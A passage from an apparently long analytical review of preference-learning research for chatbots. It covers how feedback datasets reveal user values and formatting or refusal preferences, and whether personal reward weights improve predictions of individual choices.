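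The length and content of a list also depend on how researchers make it. Vodrahalli and colleagues got 21 categories with a cutoff of 1%, and a different cutoff would have given a different number. Su and colleagues collected 186,253 inferred reasons why particular responses suited particular users, and condensed them into 13 factors. They prompted for a psychological theory behind each reason, and their factors have names like "cognitive load" and "identity belonging". The prompt for the Arena votes was about style, and it yielded categories such as clarity and conciseness.

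### The comparison with faces and personality

Vodrahalli and colleagues compare their categories with eigenfaces, a small set of standard face-like images from Turk and Pentland's 1991 work. A computer can approximate a photograph of a face by adding these images together in the right amounts. They also mention the Big Five model of personality, which describes people by their scores on five broad traits.

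The comparison makes the claim more believable. Faces differ in thousands of small ways, yet a few numbers can summarize much of the difference, and preferences could work similarly. But each face has its own amount of each eigenface, and each person has their own score on each trait, so researchers can check how well those numbers reproduce the original photographs or questionnaire answers. The Arena study assigns no such numbers to users. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that a combination of the categories could represent each user, but they leave this to future work.

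The dataset would have made it difficult to compare individuals. Its anonymous user IDs let researchers link votes by the same person, but there are only about 2.5 conversations per user, even before the exclusions, which is too few to estimate 21 weights for each person. The study therefore pooled the votes and did not compare people, so the analysis does not support the phrase "across individuals".

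Factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, is closer to the approach in the personality research. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* describes four chatbot rating dimensions derived from a factor analysis.

### Named dimensions with weights

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a later method that supplies the missing scores and weights. It also begins with reasons from a language model, but without needing to know what anyone chose. The model reads 100 pairs of options and writes five reasons someone might prefer each option. It then condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, each with a description of its low and high ends.

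Next, the model judges which of two options has more of each quality, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns those judgments into scores. The last step connects the scores to embeddings, lists of 4,096 numbers that represent the options' text. For each dimension $k$, a regression finds a direction $v_k$ along which the embeddings $\phi$ best track the scores. A person's choices between options $a$ and $a'$ then determine their weights $\theta_k$:

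$$P(a \text{ preferred to } a') = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_k\, v_k^\top\big[\phi(a)-\phi(a')\big]\right).$$

The weights can be negative, so the model can represent someone who dislikes humor as well as someone who doesn't care about it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on moral dilemmas and movies, with about 450 participants in each study and 20 choices per person. Among the roughly 150 participants in each study who only made choices, ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for movies. Random directions are a weak baseline. Ten principal components (the directions along which the options vary most) did about as well as the named dimensions for movies but worse for dilemmas.

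Other participants could confirm or remove the preferences the model inferred from each choice. In the movie study, this feedback didn't improve predictions, but participants preferred the summaries of their tastes that it produced. People can find an account of their preferences convincing even when it doesn't predict their choices any better, which is another reason to be cautious about raters' approval of GPT-4o's explanations.

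For chatbot responses, the method produced 15 dimensions, including conciseness, structure, clarity, emotional resonance and depth. Several resemble the Arena categories. Together they cover 6.2% of the variance in the embeddings, while the best possible 15 directions would cover about 43%. Like the 89%, the 6.2% does not measure human preferences, because embeddings also reflect subject matter and other differences that may not affect anyone's choice. For moral dilemmas, the ten dimensions covered only 15% of the variance but still helped to predict choices. The chatbot dimensions come from 50 responses, and Wojtowicz and colleagues did not test whether they predict people's choices.

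## Whether model responses vary enough to reveal people's values

A list of preference categories drawn from response pairs leaves out whatever the two responses had in common. If both replies to a grieving user are secular, the user's choice can't show whether they wanted a reply that mentioned faith. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how often responses are too similar to reveal a preference. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and gave the same prompts to 21 language models.

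### Two dimensions of values

The researchers took two dimensions from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who derived them from the long-running World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which put more weight on reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security and go with low trust in others, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, autonomy and a say in political decisions.

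*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that both axes come from a factor analysis of ten survey measures. These include how important God is in a person's life, whether they think abortion is ever justifiable, how happy they are and whether they would sign a petition. A country's position on the two-dimensional map is the average of its respondents' scores.

These values can appear in responses to ordinary requests. Zhang and colleagues asked a small Llama model to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia. The English response praised civic engagement and inclusivity, which are self-expression themes. The Hindi response emphasized free access, accuracy and saving time, which are closer to survival values.

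The team first ran an exploratory study with about 200 people per country, who could write their own preferred replies. The two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions separated people's preferences more clearly than individualism or views of gender roles did, so 70% of the prompts in the main survey were about those two dimensions.

### What people chose and what the models wrote

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching national populations on age, gender, education and region. The 60 prompts covered everyday uses, such as asking who the Normans were or what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece. Each participant saw 20 of them and picked one of four short responses, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default response, and the researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends of a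 dimension and a balanced position.

A traditional choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular-rational one 1, and each participant's score was the average across their choices. The other dimension was scored the same way. The main analysis left out choices of the default response. In all five countries, scores clustered around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people fell in each quadrant of the map.

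Chance probably accounts for part of that spread. Participants saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if they were evenly divided. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, which leaves about three scored choices per dimension. Someone who picked at random three times would score off the midpoint 74% of the time. The scores are therefore a rough guide to any one person's values, and their spread overstates how much people differ.

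The researchers collected 20 open-ended responses per prompt from each of the 21 models, which ranged from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to small open models. GPT-4o judged which way each response leaned relative to the balanced one that participants had seen, and its judgments matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time. In English, nearly every model's average fell in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less uniformly, and some fell on the traditional and survival side in Hindi.

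Zhang and colleagues report that the English responses align with only 41% of human preferences. They took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This figure doesn't measure satisfaction, and many of the other 59% may have liked the default responses they saw. The scoring may also make the models look more extreme than they are, because a response slightly more secular than the balanced one gets the same score of 1 as a strongly secular one.

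*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) finds that the estimated similarity between models can virtually disappear when the analyst changes the baseline for independent behavior, and that it also depends on the models and questions chosen. Figures like the 41% are open to this criticism. But the difficulty of learning preferences doesn't depend on a baseline. If no candidate response mentions faith, people can't choose one that does.

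The 21 models are now old, but newer ones also lean in a common direction. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini on ten personal dilemmas and compared their advice with World Values Survey data from ten countries. Overall, all three models were more individualist than the survey data. The difference was largest for Nigeria and reversed only for Japan.

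### Why more samples do not solve the problem

Developers usually build preference datasets by sampling several responses independently. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its words. Even at a fairly high temperature of 1, a set of four responses from one model included a traditional response only 15% of the time and a survival response 30% of the time, averaged across models. Given the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o agreed to chat all four times, in nearly the same words.

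Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in the responses. The uniformity seems to come mostly from training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that fine-tuning on reasoning examples reduced one measure of diversity by 62%, while changing the sampling settings, including lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, reduced it by 11%. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that higher temperatures can increase diversity somewhat, but more varied text doesn't necessarily express more varied values. A response may begin with "Sure" instead of "Of course" and give the same advice.

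If two responses express a value equally, a user's choice between them doesn't reveal how much the user cares about that value. In the Bradley–Terry formula with personal weights, each weight multiplies the difference between the responses' scores on one axis, so the weight drops out when the scores are equal. For example, if both responses score the same on religiosity, a devout user and an atheist whose other weights match will choose between them with identical probabilities, and we can't tell the two users apart however many such comparisons they make.

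Comparisons between similar responses provide information about people's values, but each one provides little. Suppose every pair differs by $d$ on one axis, the choices are close to 50–50 and the other weights are known. After $n$ comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight on that axis is about $2/(d\sqrt{n})$. Reducing it to 0.5 takes 16 comparisons when $d = 1$ and 1,600 when $d = 0.1$.

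Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a general version. Their guarantee for learned weights measures error with the matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top,$$

where $\Delta_i$ lists the differences between the two responses' features in comparison $i$. If the responses never differ in some direction, errors in that direction count as zero, so the guarantee does nothing to limit them.

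The problem remains even if we don't assume that rewards are weighted sums. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that even when the Bradley–Terry formula is correct, the best fit is guaranteed to recover preferences only for the kinds of pairs that people compared. If the data contain no pairs of a secular reply and a religious one, any prediction about which people prefer is extrapolation.

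Both the responses and the users' preferences need to vary enough. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves that when researchers learn the axes and the personal weights together, they can reach the fastest rates of learning only if the users' weights together cover every direction that could change which response is best.

### Asking for contrasting candidates

To address this, Zhang and colleagues propose having one model write all the candidates together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because once the model has written one kind of response, it is less likely to write another of that kind. The method raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%. For the procrastination prompt, GPT-4o now also suggested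 talking through the task or working on it for just five minutes.

To test whether contrasting candidates make values easier to learn, the researchers took 6,071 opening prompts from PRISM and used about 90% of them for training. They compared three sets of candidate responses, which were independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and contrasting responses from Llama 3.3 70B. A GPT-4o judge replaced human participants and always chose the response closest to one of the four values, such as tradition. The researchers then trained or prompted two Llama models to follow those choices. On the remaining prompts, the same judge compared their responses with the original Llama models' responses, with a 50% win rate meaning no change.

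These are the win rates for Llama 3.3 70B after direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model:

| Value the judge favored | One model, independent samples | 21 models, original PRISM responses | One model, contrasting responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
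| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

Contrasting responses from one model gave better results than the original PRISM responses from 21 models in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model size. The exception was the smaller model prompted with examples of survival choices. Win rates of around 60% show that the models learned something from the PRISM responses, so Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say that standard methods cannot learn these preferences from them. Still, the improvement from using contrasting responses is large.

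Using the same judge for training and testing is reasonable here because the goal is to find out whether a perfectly consistent preference, expressed on more than 5,000 prompts, shows up in the data clearly enough to be usable. Real people choose less consistently and far less often, so the results from independent samples, which are already weak, would probably be weaker with real people.

The strong results for contrasting candidates need more caution because some trained models announced their values instead of just applying them. In answering a question about organic food, a model trained on secular-rational examples twice described itself as a critical thinker. A judge looking for secular values may reward such statements more than a user would.

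Prompting for contrast also has limits. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that stories remained alike even when the prompt told the model to avoid its earlier ones. An instruction to vary values also might not vary humor, length or other qualities the researcher hasn't thought of.

Zhang and colleagues present the two dimensions as a minimum test, not a complete account of human values. A preference dataset should at least reveal differences this broad and well documented. Failing the test is strong evidence against a dataset, but a dataset that passes may still miss other preferences. They therefore consider their evidence for contrasting candidates weaker than their evidence against independent sampling.

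### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three contrasting responses and one default response, all from Llama 3.3 70B. In later turns, all four responses contrasted. The prompt told the model not to open with phrases such as "From Y perspective", which should reduce how often responses state their values outright.

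About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so personal weights are easier to estimate. At least ten annotators answered each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can check whether people agree about the same responses and can begin to separate shared features from personal ones. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices in their own words. Later studies have used the dataset to extract features that predict choices, and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) fits personal weights to it.

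The annotators are not a representative sample. All of them needed some English, even those who annotated in Hindi or Portuguese, and most had a college education. In India, 69% were men. The researchers provide subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, with 2,215 people in total, but could not balance them on education.

### Why learned axes can look few

Suppose users care about ten qualities, but the responses in a dataset differ in only three. A low-rank reward model, which builds every user's reward from the same few learned components, will learn at most three useful axes. Adding a fourth won't improve pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons, because those responses also differ in only three qualities. A researcher could reasonably conclude that three axes are enough for this dataset, but not that they capture everything its users care about.

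The missing axes also limit what steering can do. Suppose the reference model mentions faith in 1% of its replies to grieving users. If an axis scored those replies one point higher than the others, steering with a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.2 would raise their probability to about 60%. The model can already write the replies, as Zhang and colleagues emphasize, but without a relevant axis the user has no weight to increase. The preference front will look complete because it includes only trade-offs between the axes the researchers found.

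The 21 Chatbot Arena categories describe differences between default responses from models available in 2023, so the absence of a category for religion or tradition is little evidence of what visitors wanted. PRISM participants rated responses to the same message very differently, but those responses could have differed mostly in quality and little in values.

If the responses in a dataset don't differ in some quality, users' choices between them can't show whether they care about it. The number of axes that reliably predict choices in the dataset is therefore best read as the minimum number that matter to its users, though none of this shows that many more do.

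### Whether survey values matter for everyday requests

Someone who wants a gift idea or a summary may not care whether the response is traditional or secular. The survey results offer some support for this objection. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions explain much of the variation between countries in the World Values Survey, but they did not separate the five countries studied here. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompts were everyday and nonpolitical.

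The popularity of the default response points the same way. Random picking would have selected it 25% of the time, but participants chose it far more often:

| Country | Share of choices that went to the default response |
|---|---|
| United States | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

Many people may simply have preferred a response that the model wrote without trying to represent a value. But this default response usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, so some people may have chosen it for those values. With the default included, scores shifted toward self-expression, though many people remained on the survival side. The traditional-to-secular scores stayed balanced. We can't tell from the survey how much of the default's appeal came from its values and how much from its quality.

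The design may also have made values seem more relevant than they usually are. For each prompt, the researchers looked for a dimension that produced clearly distinct and equally plausible responses. Many real requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula, have no such dimension. But the design may have understated the relevance of values in another way, because participants judged replies to other people's questions. Someone who is actually grieving may care much more about whether the reply mentions faith.

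The weak link between survey values and everyday choices is a problem for methods that infer one from the other. *PLURAL* (2026), for example, has a language model turn people's World Values Survey answers into synthetic preferences between chatbot responses. Those preferences may reflect what people believe about religion or family but not which response they would choose.

The objection is a good reason not to add a slider for traditional values based on this survey. But the argument about uniform responses applies equally to warmth, humor or detail. Researchers can only find out whether one of these qualities matters for gift ideas or summaries by showing people gift ideas or summaries that differ in it.

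## Which response features predict choices in seven feedback datasets

How many axes a preference dataset supports depends on how its responses differ and which of those differences affect people's choices. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined both in seven datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. They released the study in October 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

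Before using any votes, the method looks for measurable preferences, meaning those a dataset can reveal because its responses differ in that respect. This avoids a weakness of the 21 Arena categories, where GPT-4o was told which response had won before it generated possible reasons for the win.

Four of the datasets are Chatbot Arena (in larger and newer releases than the 2023 votes), Community Alignment, HH-RLHF and PRISM. The other three are Reddit comments ranked by upvotes, the safety comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF, and the comparisons used to train the open model Tulu 3. Movva and colleagues kept only English conversations and removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems.

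### From two responses to 32 features

The method starts with an embedding of each response, here a list of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting one embedding from the other captures how the two responses differ, but not in a form that a person can interpret.

A sparse autoencoder makes it readable. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and a sparse one may use only a few of its features for any one input. Here it approximates the difference between the embeddings $e_A$ and $e_B$ as

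$$e_A - e_B \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j\, d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is a fixed direction for feature $j$, and $z_j$ is how much the two responses differ in that feature. Training looks for the 32 directions that give the best reconstruction when, on average, only four of the $z_j$ per pair are not zero. In each batch of pairs, the network keeps the largest values, four times as many as there are pairs, and sets the rest to zero. One pair may therefore use two features and another seven.

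The sign of $z_j$ shows which response has more of the feature. Suppose response A is a bulleted packing list and response B is a paragraph that recommends an eco-friendly backpack. The pair might get +2 for lists, −1.5 for sustainability and zero for nearly every other feature.

A typical pair has four features, but these differ between pairs, so there are more than four axes overall. Movva and colleagues chose the total of 32 after trying 16, 64 and 128. Using 128 instead of 32 increased the number of distinct features in Community Alignment from 24 to 72, but the larger networks predicted choices no better on average across the seven datasets.

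### How the features get their names

The autoencoder's features come without descriptions, so GPT-5 writes them. For each feature, it reads five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and briefly describes what separates the responses. It does this five times, with different samples of pairs. GPT-5 mini then marks which response better fits each description in 300 other pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the description whose marks correlate best with $z_j$, and drop the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant. This left 160 of the 224 features in the seven datasets, ranging from 16 in PKU-SafeRLHF to 31 in Community Alignment.

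The method never uses the written explanations in Community Alignment, so they provide an independent check on the features. In 60% of 5,000 comparisons, a language model judged that the annotator's explanation mentioned at least one of the roughly four features active in that pair. The rate was 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features, so a good part of the matching occurs because the feature descriptions are general enough to fit many explanations. Retraining on HH-RLHF with a different random seed or embedding model gave similar features.

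The names are still approximate. In PRISM, two features with similar names have opposite estimated effects on a response's chance of winning: "neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions" (+5 percentage points) and "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone" (−8 points). A developer who built a slider from either name could move the model in the wrong direction.

### Estimating what each feature does to a choice

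Only now do the votes come in. For each feature separately, a logistic regression estimates

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in word count. Including $\ell$ holds length constant, so a feature gets no credit merely for being common in long responses. The coefficient $\beta_j$ gives the direction and strength of the preference.

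Movva and colleagues also report a measure that is easier to interpret, which is how much a response's predicted win rate changes when it has more of a feature than its rival instead of less. In Chatbot Arena, refusing the request lowers the predicted win rate by 31 points. If two responses are otherwise evenly matched, the one that refuses wins roughly 35% of the time and the one that answers wins 65%.

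These are the named features with the largest estimated effects in each direction:

| Dataset | Most liked | Most disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Paragraphs instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Going along with violent or illegal requests (−14) |
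| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A reflective, essay-like answer (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
| Tulu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | A short, minimal response (−34) |

Many of the predictive features are ordinary signs of quality, but others depend on which responses people happened to see. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability carries a 34-point penalty, although 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically center or left. In one example, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and a candidate response lectured them about renting or buying secondhand. Annotators probably disliked the irrelevance, but a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize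 sustainability even when someone asks about it.

These effects are correlations. A feature can predict choices because it tends to appear with something else that people like, and no experiment here changed one feature while keeping the rest of the response the same.

### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues measure prediction with AUC, the area under the curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives response A a higher chance of winning in a randomly chosen comparison that A won than in one that response B won. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. AUC is often higher than pairwise accuracy. In Community Alignment, for example, a reward model with an AUC of about 0.77 had a pairwise accuracy of 69%.

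That reward model is Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, fine-tuned on the choices in each dataset. It gives an estimate of how predictable the choices are. An 8B model was generally no better.

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
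| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| **Average** | **0.672** | **0.703** | **0.766** | **67%** |

The 67% is the average of the five shares in the last column. It means that the features recover, on average, 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, not that they explain 67% of people's choices.

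This is good evidence that a moderately short list of features can predict choices nearly as well as full embeddings. Replacing 1,536 numbers with 32 lowers AUC by only 0.03 on average, and hardly at all in PRISM. About two-thirds of the gap to the reward model remains even when a regression uses the full embeddings, so the shortness of the list can't explain most of the gap. Embeddings probably miss whether an answer is correct. The features also describe only the responses, while the reward model reads the prompt too, but adding the prompt to the embeddings helped little on average. In HH-RLHF, letting the effect of a response's features depend on the prompt raised AUC from 0.647 to 0.674, which still left most of the gap.

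But 32 features is many more than the two or three axes in systems like MAESTRO. Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset and didn't test a shared list, so the result doesn't show that one list of 32 would work everywhere. A shared list would probably have to be longer, since Community Alignment has features for luxury and off-the-beaten-path travel tips, PRISM has one for answers about Israel and Palestine, and Tulu 3 has one for computer-readable formatting.

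The number of features that predict choices also depends on the responses being compared. In Chatbot Arena, only 7 of the 22 named features significantly predicted choices. In Community Alignment, whose candidate responses came from a prompt asking for diverse values, 29 of 31 did. Community Alignment is also the largest dataset, which makes small effects easier to detect, but the difference is consistent with the idea that ordinary datasets reveal fewer preferences because their responses are similar.

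PRISM and Community Alignment are useful to compare because participants in both received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. The features that predict choices in PRISM, where the responses came independently from 21 models, are mostly about tone and whether the model engages with a sensitive subject, while those in Community Alignment are mostly about what the response recommends.

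A competing method, Inverse Constitutional AI, found predictive features that the autoencoder's strongest ones didn't cover. It uses principles that a language model proposes, like those that Clifford and colleagues tested. Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from each method in five datasets. Tested separately, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 features were significant, compared with 28 of the other method's 50. When both sets were included in one regression, 34 and 21 remained significant. Some of those 21 might overlap with autoencoder features outside the top ten, but they are still a reason not to treat one method's list as complete.

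The reward model and the features both learn from pooled choices, so neither would benefit from a feature that half the annotators love and half hate.

### Opposite preferences in different datasets

Each autoencoder learned its own features, so Movva and colleagues needed a common set to compare datasets. They picked 12 general features and had GPT-5 mini mark which response showed more of each in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. They estimated the effects as before, with length held constant.

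Preferences in Chatbot Arena and Reddit were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. A flippant joke raised a response's predicted win rate on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal, expressive tone, with jokes, exclamations or emoji, was popular in Chatbot Arena but had a negative effect in PRISM, the largest effect there of all 12 features. Reddit users favored a critical stance that stressed harms, but Community Alignment annotators did not.

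These reversals could come from different people, different requests or different candidate responses, and the datasets differ in all three. Reddit users vote on comments that people wrote, often in reply to a question the voter didn't ask. PRISM participants asked language models their own questions, many of them about abortion, religion or war, and rated the short answers. The same person could enjoy a joke in a hobby forum and dislike a chatbot's joke about abortion.

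*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), an independent comparison, suggests that complete reversals are uncommon for traits that appear often. It used a language model to mark 40 fixed traits in Chatbot Arena, PRISM and MultiPref. In MultiPref, several people judged each of 10,000 pairs. The win rates, converted from the paper's agreement scores, show how often the response with more of a trait won. The share of pairs in which the trait differed is in parentheses.

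| Trait | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 58% (96%) | 64% (94%) | 68% (96%) |
| More factually correct | 68% (30%) | 76% (26%) | 76% (14%) |
| More casual language | 60% (12%) | 35% (17%) | 60% (7%) |
| More humor | 69% (5%) | 42% (1%) | 73% (2%) |
| Refuses to answer | 13% (7%) | 34% (16%) | 59% (5%) |

Length and correctness predict choices in the same direction in all seven datasets. The association with humor reverses in PRISM, but only 1% of the pairs there differ in humor, too few for a clear result. The evidence for a dislike of casual language in PRISM is stronger. These win rates don't control for length, so they aren't directly comparable with the effects that Movva and colleagues estimated.

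MultiPref provides a partial test of whether the reversals occur because different people judged the datasets, since its experts and non-experts judged the same pairs. Both groups favored the same traits to similar degrees. Findeis and colleagues score each trait from −1 to 1, and the preference for longer responses was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgments and 0.37 in both non-expert sets. In Chatbot Arena it was 0.16, so changing the dataset made more difference than changing the type of judge. But the score shrinks toward zero for traits on which the two responses rarely differ, so similar scores are weak evidence that the groups agree about humor or refusals. Experts and non-experts may also differ less from each other than Reddit users and PRISM participants do.

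### Why refusals lose in some datasets and win in others

The label "refusal" can cover opposite preferences in different datasets. In the Chatbot Arena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had typically declined a toxic or sexual request while the other had complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. In HH-RLHF, a response that complied with a violent or illegal request lost 14 points.

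PRISM participants also disliked refusals. Responses that declined to express any opinion on a controversial topic lost 14 points, as did Chatbot Arena responses that avoided sexual content. A person might want a model to discuss politics but not write erotica, or the reverse, and a single refusal axis could not represent that preference.

The task may also affect how people judge refusals. Part of HH-RLHF is about harmlessness, so the instructions may account for some of its support for refusals. In MultiPref, several people judged each pair, so most of them were evaluating a response to someone else's request, whereas a Chatbot Arena visitor who sees a refusal has just had their own request turned down. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Pasch of about 50,000 Arena votes found that refusing on ethical grounds cut a response's win rate from 36% to 8%.

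Kireyev's own study comes closer to holding the request fixed. Because a model samples its responses, it sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used that variation in public chat logs to estimate how a refusal affects the chance that a user sends another message. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and log with precise enough data, a refusal lowered that chance by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. One of those six had a positive but very uncertain estimate, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users who retried the refused request. Users can continue a conversation without liking the response, but the results suggest that the effect of a refusal varies by model and user.

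People's reactions to a refusal also depend on how it is worded. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation raised satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that the way a model responded explained 22% of the variation in people's ratings of how ethically appropriate the response was, while the user's intent explained less than 0.1%. People reacted worst to direct refusals and least negatively to partial answers. People will therefore look more hostile to refusals in a dataset full of curt ones than in a dataset full of considerate ones.

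Differences in the requests and candidate responses probably explain much of the conflict over refusals. There is too little evidence on humor and informality to separate the three explanations. Settling the question would require showing the same responses to people recruited from each source, then asking them to judge responses to other kinds of requests.

A model can learn a preference for unsafe answers from feedback data, whatever the cause of that preference. Movva and colleagues reversed the winner in up to 1,000 Arena comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on a safety test reached 46%, compared with 9% when trained on the original data and 25% for guessing, with no significant loss on other tests. Developers therefore have to decide which preferences to follow, however accurately they can measure them.

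### Paragraphs or lists

The clearest evidence of differences between individuals comes from Community Alignment, where many annotators made enough choices for separate estimates. Movva and colleagues gave each person $u$ their own coefficient for a feature and assumed that these coefficients follow a bell curve:

$$\beta_{j,u} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, s_j^2).$$

The mean $\beta_j$ is the typical preference, and the standard deviation $s_j$ shows how much people differ. The procedure fits a regression for each annotator, then estimates $s_j$ after allowing for the error in those fits. Without this correction, people with the same preferences would appear to differ by chance.

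The last column below, calculated from the rounded means and standard deviations, gives the share of people whose preference would have the opposite sign from the average.

| Feature in Community Alignment | Mean | Standard deviation | Implied share with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafts in plain prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
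| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Does not discuss food | 0.02 | 0.07 | about 40% |

People differ far more on paragraphs versus lists than on any other feature. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs, which matches the table apart from rounding. They base this on the bell curve, not a count of annotators. For someone one standard deviation below the mean, a typical difference in this feature cuts the odds of choosing the paragraph-style response by more than half. Someone one standard deviation above the mean has almost no preference, and people who strongly prefer paragraphs are further above it.

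The share of people who disagree with the average preference can be misleading. For the food feature, it is about 40%, but hardly anyone feels strongly. A slider is more useful where preferences have a large standard deviation, even if fewer people disagree with the majority.

The ranking of features by how much people's preferences differ is fairly stable. When Movva and colleagues split the annotators into two random halves, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.77. They also found that the preference for paragraphs varied with age, education and gender, while the preference for cultural or spiritual reflections varied most clearly with politics.

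Almost everyone prefers direct, practical suggestions, so weighting this feature separately for each user would add little. Of the 31 features, only formatting stands out as one where a substantial minority wants the opposite of what most people want. The standard axes of helpfulness, harmlessness and humor don't measure formatting directly, though ChatGPT has a setting for headers and lists.

Movva and colleagues then tested whether learning an annotator's preference for paragraphs or lists improves predictions. They fitted a general model to annotators with few comparisons. For each remaining annotator, they adjusted only the coefficient for paragraphs versus lists, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. They then predicted the person's other choices with and without the adjustment. With 16 conversations, the adjustment raised AUC by 1.1%.

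That is a small gain for the most divisive feature in the dataset, partly because the two responses differ on this feature in only 16% of pairs, and a personal coefficient can't change the prediction for the others. A user who hates bullet points might notice a much larger improvement, because a chatbot that knows this can avoid them in every response.

When only a few conversations were available, choosing those whose responses differed most in formatting improved the predictions more than choosing at random. A product could therefore learn a new user's formatting preference by showing them a few answers in both formats. Movva and colleagues chose formatting partly because adapting to it carries little risk, whereas adapting to someone's politics could surround them with views they already hold. They did not adjust many features at once, because even Community Alignment has too few choices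 per person to estimate that many coefficients reliably.

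## Whether fitting personal weights improves predictions of users' choices

Giving each Community Alignment annotator a single personal weight, for paragraphs versus lists, slightly improved predictions of their choices. Low-rank reward models learn the axes themselves from people's choices and give each user a personal weight on every axis. If users differ in several ways at once, this should help more than adjusting for formatting alone. Several research groups report that it does, sometimes by a wide margin, but the study that most directly isolates the personal weights found that removing them made almost no difference.

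### How a few choices can place a new user

A low-rank reward model scores response $y$ to prompt $x$ for user $u$ as

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V w_u.$$

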